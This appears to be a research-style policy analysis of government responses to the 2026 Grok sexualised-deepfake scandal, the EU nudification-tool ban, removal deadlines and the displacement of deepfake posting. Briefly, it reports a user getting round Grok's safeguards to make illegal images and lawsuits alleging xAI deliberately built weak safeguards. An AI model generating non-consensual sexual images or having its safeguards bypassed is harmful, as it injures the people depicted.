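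### How governments organise AI policy

Two studies have applied qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding combinations of conditions that go with an outcome, to AI policy. In *Destined for Balance?*, Sun and Chen (2025) examined why some states govern AI from the centre while others share the work with local governments, companies and civil society. They scored eight states from 0 (most centralised) to 1 (most decentralised): China 0.97, the United States 0.88, Germany 0.69, France 0.52, Brazil 0.32, India and Singapore 0.18 each, and Russia 0.02. The conditions they considered were national income per person, research capacity and the level of ethical risk from AI.

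High income combined with strong research was associated with decentralised governance (consistency 0.86, coverage 0.77). Weak research was associated with centralised governance when combined with either high income or high ethical risk.

The result for decentralised governance is sensitive to the threshold for consistency. When Sun and Chen raised it from 0.80 to 0.85, high income and strong research were enough only when combined with high ethical risk, and coverage fell to 0.53. Income also does little to separate decentralised from centralised governance, because seven of the eight states counted as mostly high-income. High income's consistency as a necessary condition was 0.96 for decentralised governance and 0.85 for centralised governance.

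Sun and Chen score China as the least centralised of these eight states, but few political scientists would agree. Their decentralisation score includes the number of open AI models, datasets and developer communities, and their research capacity score includes publications, patents and AI systems. A country with a large AI industry will tend to score high on both, regardless of who makes its rules. Part of the link between research capacity and decentralisation therefore comes from how they measured the two.

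Sun and Chen's measure of ethical risk includes the number of AI incidents that governments reported between 2017 and 2023, which is the closest their study comes to examining incidents. They expected to find centralised governance in countries whose governments played down ethical risks, but found it in countries that combined weak research with high ethical risk. Only India and Brazil clearly fit that combination, and a government that reports more incidents may simply be more open about them.

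### Why some American states propose more AI laws

The 50 American states are easier to compare than countries because they share a federal constitution and a national news market. Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) analysed 385 AI bills in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*. They examined how the number of bills introduced in each state, whether or not they became law, related to the age of the population, income, poverty, the governor's party and how the state's voters lean.

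States tended to have many bills if they combined a young population with Democratic-leaning voters, or high income with a Democratic governor. New York, California, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey and Washington had both combinations. States tended to have few bills if they had a Republican-leaning electorate, an older and poorer population, or an older population and a Republican governor.

Denford and colleagues conclude that some states don't pass AI laws because they lack the money and staff to write them, while others have the means but object to regulation on principle. This distinction is useful for countries too, because the two kinds of inaction look the same in a dataset but have different remedies.

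The number of bills is a weak measure of how strictly a state regulates AI. Some legislatures introduce far more bills than others on every subject, and a single politician can introduce several that fail. The coding is also inconsistent, since Virginia has a Republican governor in one combination and a Democratic governor in another. Moving one state can change a combination that only a few states share.

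### Readiness for AI

Wealth and administrative skill might help governments respond to AI problems. In *Is a new world order taking shape in the age of AI?*, Sadegh-Zadeh, Kello and colleagues studied an index of how ready 193 governments are to use AI, based on skills, infrastructure, data and institutions. The United States scored 84.8 out of 100 in 2023 and Singapore 82.0, while Syria scored about 18. Four other sources ranked countries in much the same order.

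A combined measure of readiness accounted for about 82 per cent of the variation in a United Nations index of how well governments deliver services online. A strong correlation was almost certain, because both measures include infrastructure and skills.

Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues then looked at changes within each country. They used about 495 yearly observations from roughly 177 countries to test whether a rise in readiness led to better online services a year later. The effect was close to zero. They also ran an event study of governments' first national AI strategies. They lined countries up by the date of their first strategy, followed each for up to three years before and after it, and compared the changes with those in countries that had no strategy. The effects were again small and statistically uncertain.

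Three years may be too short for a strategy to improve public services, so the result doesn't prove that strategies are useless. But it shows that a strong correlation between countries can disappear when researchers follow the same countries over time. Every comparison of governments' reactions to Grok is between countries, so it has the same weakness.

### Which findings carry over to AI incidents

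The finding most likely to apply to AI incidents is that a shock speeds up what a government was already inclined to do. After the Grok scandal, British ministers brought into force an offence that Parliament had already passed. Australia's prime minister was pressing for AI safeguards before the Medicare breach, and Italy's Garante had used its emergency powers against Replika before it used them against ChatGPT. A government's record and unfinished plans therefore probably predict its next reaction better than its wealth or type of democracy does.

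The Huawei result fits the bans on DeepSeek from official devices. Taiwan and Australia, which rely on American protection, imposed bans within two weeks of DeepSeek's sudden popularity. India, which has no such guarantee, chose to host the model itself. The result is less useful for explaining privacy orders such as Italy's, which rest on a law that applies to companies from any country.

The Huawei finding can't simply be reversed for American products. The Philippines, an American treaty ally, blocked Grok, which would have been unlikely if reliance on American protection made governments lenient towards American companies. Washington also had years to press its allies over Huawei, but only days before the first countries blocked Grok.

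Party politics among American states probably affects general AI laws more than reactions to an incident. Democratic-leaning states introduced more AI bills, but the 35 attorneys general who wrote to xAI about Grok came from both parties. Few voters in either party object when a politician opposes sexual images of children, but they disagree about new duties for a whole industry.

Sun and Chen's scores do not match the speed of responses to Grok. France, in the middle of their scale, and India, near the centralised end, both acted on 2 January. Brazil's score is between theirs, but its warning came on day 18. Readiness for AI also does not predict speed in an obvious way, since the United States has the highest readiness score and no federal regulator acted in the first two weeks. Neither measure records whether an official has the power to order a company to act.

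None of these studies models how long governments take to respond to an AI incident, and it is unclear whether anyone has published such a model. Most measure either policies that governments settled over months or years or the number of laws they proposed. The German case suggests including the number of days until the next important election as a predictor in such a model, and this is easy to collect.

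The main obstacle is the small number of cases. A common rule of thumb in survival analysis is to have about ten events, here formal actions, for each predictor. Hendrix and Jahangir's tracker lists eight formal actions over Grok, too few for even one predictor, so researchers would need to combine several incidents.

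## Do the early differences last?

By 1 February 2026, all three governments that had blocked Grok had let it back in. The Philippine block lasted five days, the Malaysian one 12 and the Indonesian one 22. People in Jakarta could then open the chatbot as easily as people in London, so the sharpest contrast of January had disappeared within a month. Penalties and new laws take much longer, and by December the ranking of governments on these measures differed from their earlier ranking on speed.

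### Promises in exchange for access

Indonesia restored access to Grok and promised to check it afterwards. Its communications ministry accepted a written statement from X offering stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features, stricter internal rules and a procedure for responding to incidents (Marketing-Interactive, *Grok returns to Indonesia after brief regulatory pause*). As the ministry described them, none of these measures included a numerical target, such as the share of requests for nude pictures that Grok had to refuse, so inspectors would have had little to measure Grok against. Alexander Sabar, the official in charge, called the statement "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision" and threatened a new ban if the ministry found violations.

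The Philippines checked xAI's safeguards before lifting its block on Grok. Its cybercrime centre and telecommunications regulator led a technical assessment, after which Renato Paraiso, who had earlier refused to rely on X's announcements, said officials were satisfied with the safeguards, according to ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026). The agencies had at most five days for the assessment. Malaysia's regulator said it had "confirmation" that X had added safeguards, but did not say who had confirmed this or how.

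ContentAsia also counted Indonesia among the countries that had restored Grok by 26 January. The ministry said the next day that its block was still in force, so a dataset built from that article would understate the length of the Indonesian block by about a week.

The best available check on X's promises came from researchers outside government. Using data that start 18 days after Indonesia reopened access, Fontana and colleagues still found roughly 1,500 conversations in which Grok had made sexualised images of real people without consent. X had clearly not solved the problem worldwide. It may still have kept its promises to Indonesia, because some of its restrictions depended on users' location and the researchers did not record where users lived.

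### Cases that outlasted the blocks

| Case | Start | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| Paris prosecutors | 2 January: widen an existing case to cover the images | 7 May: hand the case to investigating judges |
| Ofcom | 12 January | 14 October: narrows the case |
| European Commission | 26 January | Still undecided on 3 December |
| Virginia and Oregon | November | File lawsuits |

None of the four had produced a penalty by the latest step in the table.

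Ofcom reported on 14 October that it had stopped examining three of X's duties concerning children: assessing the risks to them, protecting them, and handling reports and complaints about content harmful to them. It made no findings on these duties and may return to them. After nine months, the only change to X that Ofcom could report was the repair of an age-check fault, which it said was not directly related to the reports about Grok.

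The remaining duties cover intimate images made without consent and child abuse material, the subjects of the scandal, so the narrowing is not necessarily a retreat. Ofcom said the narrower focus would help the case progress, and it planned another update before the end of the year.

The European Commission's Grok case had been open for just over ten months on 3 December. In its first case against X, the Commission sent preliminary findings after about seven months. Its case against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, opened in April 2024, and the findings on scam advertisements came more than two and a half years later, in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). By these standards, the Grok case is neither quick nor unusually late.

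The Commission has some promising evidence. Vergnolle found that X described child abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" in one of its risk reports but rated its spread on X as a "low risk item". The Commission can compare that rating with what happened in January. Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. She wants the Commission to rule that platforms can't choose which built-in services to leave out of their risk reports.

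French prosecutors were among the first to act and have gone furthest against individuals. On 3 February police searched X's Paris office with help from Europol, the EU's police agency. The suspected offences included the sexual images, Holocaust denial by the chatbot and the promotion of far-right content, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). Musk did not appear for questioning on 20 April. On 7 May the prosecutors handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). In France this makes someone a formal suspect and can lead to a trial. If suspects don't appear, a judge can issue a warrant that gives them the same status.

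The judges had apparently not taken that step by late August. Johanna Brousse, who heads the cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office, was still calling for it in a book due out on 2 September (Noude, 2026, *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse*). Any conviction would be hard to attribute to the Grok scandal alone, since the case began before the scandal and covers much else.

The United States looked passive in January because no federal regulator acted. In November the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon filed separate but similar lawsuits against X Corp. and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which had bought xAI in February. They accuse the companies of deliberately building weak safeguards to attract users to a product that lagged behind its rivals. Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes* (2026) reports that the complaints cite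 instructions telling Grok to presume good faith and not to assume that "teenage" or "girl" meant a minor. The complaints also allege that xAI sent a national child protection centre tens of thousands of incomplete reports, and that the centre could not act in 90 per cent of cases.

By then two American states had sued, a more severe step than the investigations by Ofcom and the Commission. The courts have yet to test the allegations, and xAI has blamed a user, whom it sued in July and accused of getting round Grok's safeguards to make illegal images, according to Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026).

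The outcomes of Canada's privacy case, Brazil's 30-day warning, Japan's written request and India's notice are unclear, so these four count as missing evidence rather than as cases that ended without a penalty.

### The EU's ban on nudification tools

The scandal probably had its widest legal effect in the EU, which on 2 December 2026 began to ban AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Such tools had caused scandals for years, including one in Spain in 2023 over fake nude pictures of girls. But the Grok scandal probably drew the most public attention, according to *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026).

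Members of the European Parliament pushed for the ban, and a suitable law was already in progress. The Commission had proposed a package of changes to the AI Act on 19 November 2025, six weeks before the scandal. Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. It became law with the ban included and appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026). Without the package, the EU would have needed a separate law, and eleven months from scandal to working ban would have been very fast for a separate law.

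The package's main purpose was to make the AI Act easier on companies. It postponed the rules for stand-alone "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027, and those for AI built into certain regulated products to August 2028. European Parliament's *AI Act* quotes Arba Kokalari, one of the two members who steered the package through, as saying "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". The ban made the regime stricter, but the same law delayed much of the rest, so the ban alone is an incomplete measure of the EU's lasting response.

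The ban covers AI systems that generate child abuse material, or realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. Companies may not offer such systems in the EU unless the systems have adequate technical safeguards. Köver explains that this applies to general chatbots as well as dedicated undressing apps, and that anyone who removes the safeguards from an openly published model is liable for the altered version. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. Euronews (2026) reports that national authorities can also take a product off the EU market.

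In January the Commission had to ask whether X had assessed the risks of its platform. An authority applying the new ban can ask whether Grok itself has adequate safeguards, including in the separate Grok app, which Britain's Online Safety Act only partly covers.

But the ban may produce new differences between countries, because national authorities enforce it. Germany gave the job to its network regulator, which received more than 40 new posts for its AI duties. Austria had not named an authority by the day the ban began, according to *Schilling/Grüne* (2026), a press release from the Austrian Green party. Ireland, where Google and Meta have their European headquarters, had set up its AI office only five months earlier.

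Mantzarlis (2026) found in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most-visited undressing sites were still open to users in Germany and Italy on the first morning of the ban. The ten sites had drawn 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. To avoid harming anyone, the testers uploaded an AI-generated picture of a nonexistent person. None of the ten sites rejected the picture because of its content, eight began to undress it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free.

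This test can't prove that the sites broke the law, because it didn't require anyone's consent. A site might refuse a real person's photograph, though the sites' main precaution seems to be a box where users confirm they have permission. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators will need either full access to how the sites process pictures or legal protection for tests with photographs donated by volunteers.

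The first day is also too early to judge enforcement. One site under Estonian law appeared to have gone offline, and the Commission had asked Apple, Google and Meta how they stop the spread of such tools, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

### Removal deadlines in Britain and the United States

Britain changed its law sooner, and its offence of making intimate images without consent came into force in February. On 9 September Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. According to *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), Britain and the United States now require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours, while the EU sets no fixed deadline.

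Congress passed the American removal deadline in 2025, before the Grok incident. The US therefore has a stricter removal rule than the EU, even though its federal regulators did the least in January. The EU has a stricter rule for the tools that make the pictures. A removal rule helps a victim once a picture is online, while a rule for the tools helps only if it stops someone from making the picture.

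### How three allies ended up excluding Huawei

Governments also began far apart on whether to allow Huawei's equipment in their 5G networks. Those differences shrank too, but toward stricter policies. *Non-decision decisions in the Huawei 5G dilemma* (Krolikowski and Hall, 2023) follows Japan, Britain and Germany until 2022.

| Country | First position | Later position | How it avoided an open decision |
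|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Excludes Huawei early | The same | Announces no ban and denies having one |
| Britain | Allows Huawei in less sensitive parts of the network | Bans new installation from 2021 | Presents the ban as forced by new American export rules |
| Germany | Appears to impose only a partial ban | Adds conditions that make Huawei's participation unlikely | Splits one decision into several small ones |

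All three countries wanted to keep their trade with China and their security cooperation with the United States. Chinese officials threatened Britain and Germany with economic retaliation if they banned Huawei, while American officials warned that the United States might share less intelligence with them if they did not. Krolikowski and Hall call the result a "non-decision decision", a policy that a government never announces clearly enough to give either power an obvious target. Australia banned Huawei openly, and China then reduced its imports of Australian goods.

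Legal powers affected the speed in this case too. Japan's government assigns radio frequencies to mobile operators directly, so it could influence their choice of equipment without issuing a ban. Britain and Germany auction frequencies, so they could not influence operators in this way.

A dataset of official bans in 2019 would have recorded no action by Japan, although Japan had already excluded Huawei. Japan's request to X raised the same problem in January 2026 because it was not published at first.

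The three countries are weak evidence that early differences usually disappear. Krolikowski and Hall chose them to develop a concept and did not try to isolate the effect of American pressure. All three are also American allies, and the study of 70 economies found that countries without an American alliance were much more likely to go on accepting Huawei. Washington pressed the three allies for years to act against Huawei. It has been pressing Europe to be more lenient with X, so governments face no comparable pressure to be stricter.

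### Did speed help the victims?

Fast action helped victims mainly if it made X change Grok sooner for everyone, because a national block doesn't stop users abroad from editing photographs. The possible gain was large, since The New York Times's estimate for early January works out at about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. X made its first concession before any country had blocked Grok and its second four days after the first block. Letters, threats, blocks and bad publicity came within the same two weeks, so it's unclear from the dates how much each contributed to X's decisions. Victims in countries that did nothing benefited just as much from the changes.

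It is harder to tell whether the images then moved elsewhere. The best evidence is Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's study of three websites after the vote on the Take It Down Act and the closure of the deepfake site MrDeepfakes in spring 2025. The table compares actual posting with their estimate of posting without those events. They name the imageboard 4chan but keep the other two sites anonymous.

| Site and section | Posts per week compared with the estimate | Clear difference? |
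|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 more | Probably |
| Website A, deepfakes | 737 more | Yes |
| Website B, AI-generated | 103 more | Yes |
| Website B, fakes | 17 more | No |
| Website B, celebrities | 65 fewer | No |

To test whether chance could explain a gap, they repeated the calculation for each ordinary section as if it had been the one affected. In the first three rows, the deepfake section differed from its estimate more than any other section. On 4chan they had only ten sections to compare, so even the most extreme result could arise by chance one time in ten. 4chan had also just been offline for eleven days.

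The increases are hard to attribute to the law because posting on Website A began to rise in mid-March, before the vote and around the time of a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act. Still, no section showed a clear fall. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts on the 4chan board, 86 per cent asked for sexual deepfakes, mostly of private people such as girlfriends, colleagues and classmates.

Other sites also grew or opened after earlier crackdowns. After Congress passed laws against online sex trafficking in 2018, two large advertising sites closed, and within months offshore sites had more advertisements and visitors. MrDeepfakes had opened a week after the discussion site Reddit banned its deepfake forum.

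Two differences between Grok and these sites probably made action against Grok more effective. One company controlled Grok, and Grok posted the pictures under the victim's photograph, where her friends and followers could see them. A user who moves to an undressing site has to make the picture there and share it separately, which may put off people who acted on a whim. The extra step is less likely to stop determined users, such as the 170 people behind more than half of the cases that Fontana and colleagues found. The ten leading undressing sites had more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, but without a comparable figure for January, nobody can tell how many of those visitors came from Grok.

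European rules are also weakest on the sites where such users would go. Shultz and colleagues point out that the EU's strongest duties apply to the largest platforms, while most sexual deepfakes are on small and often offshore sites. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 46 women, about one in six of the female members, to deepfake pornography. That count includes women linked through pages that only advertised an undressing app beside a politician's portrait, or through old search results whose content may no longer be online. Eight women appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online.

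Shultz and colleagues therefore want to impose duties on the firms such sites depend on, including app stores, payment companies and web hosts. That approach can close a site quickly. MrDeepfakes shut down because a supplier withdrew its service, though posting on the other sites kept growing afterwards.
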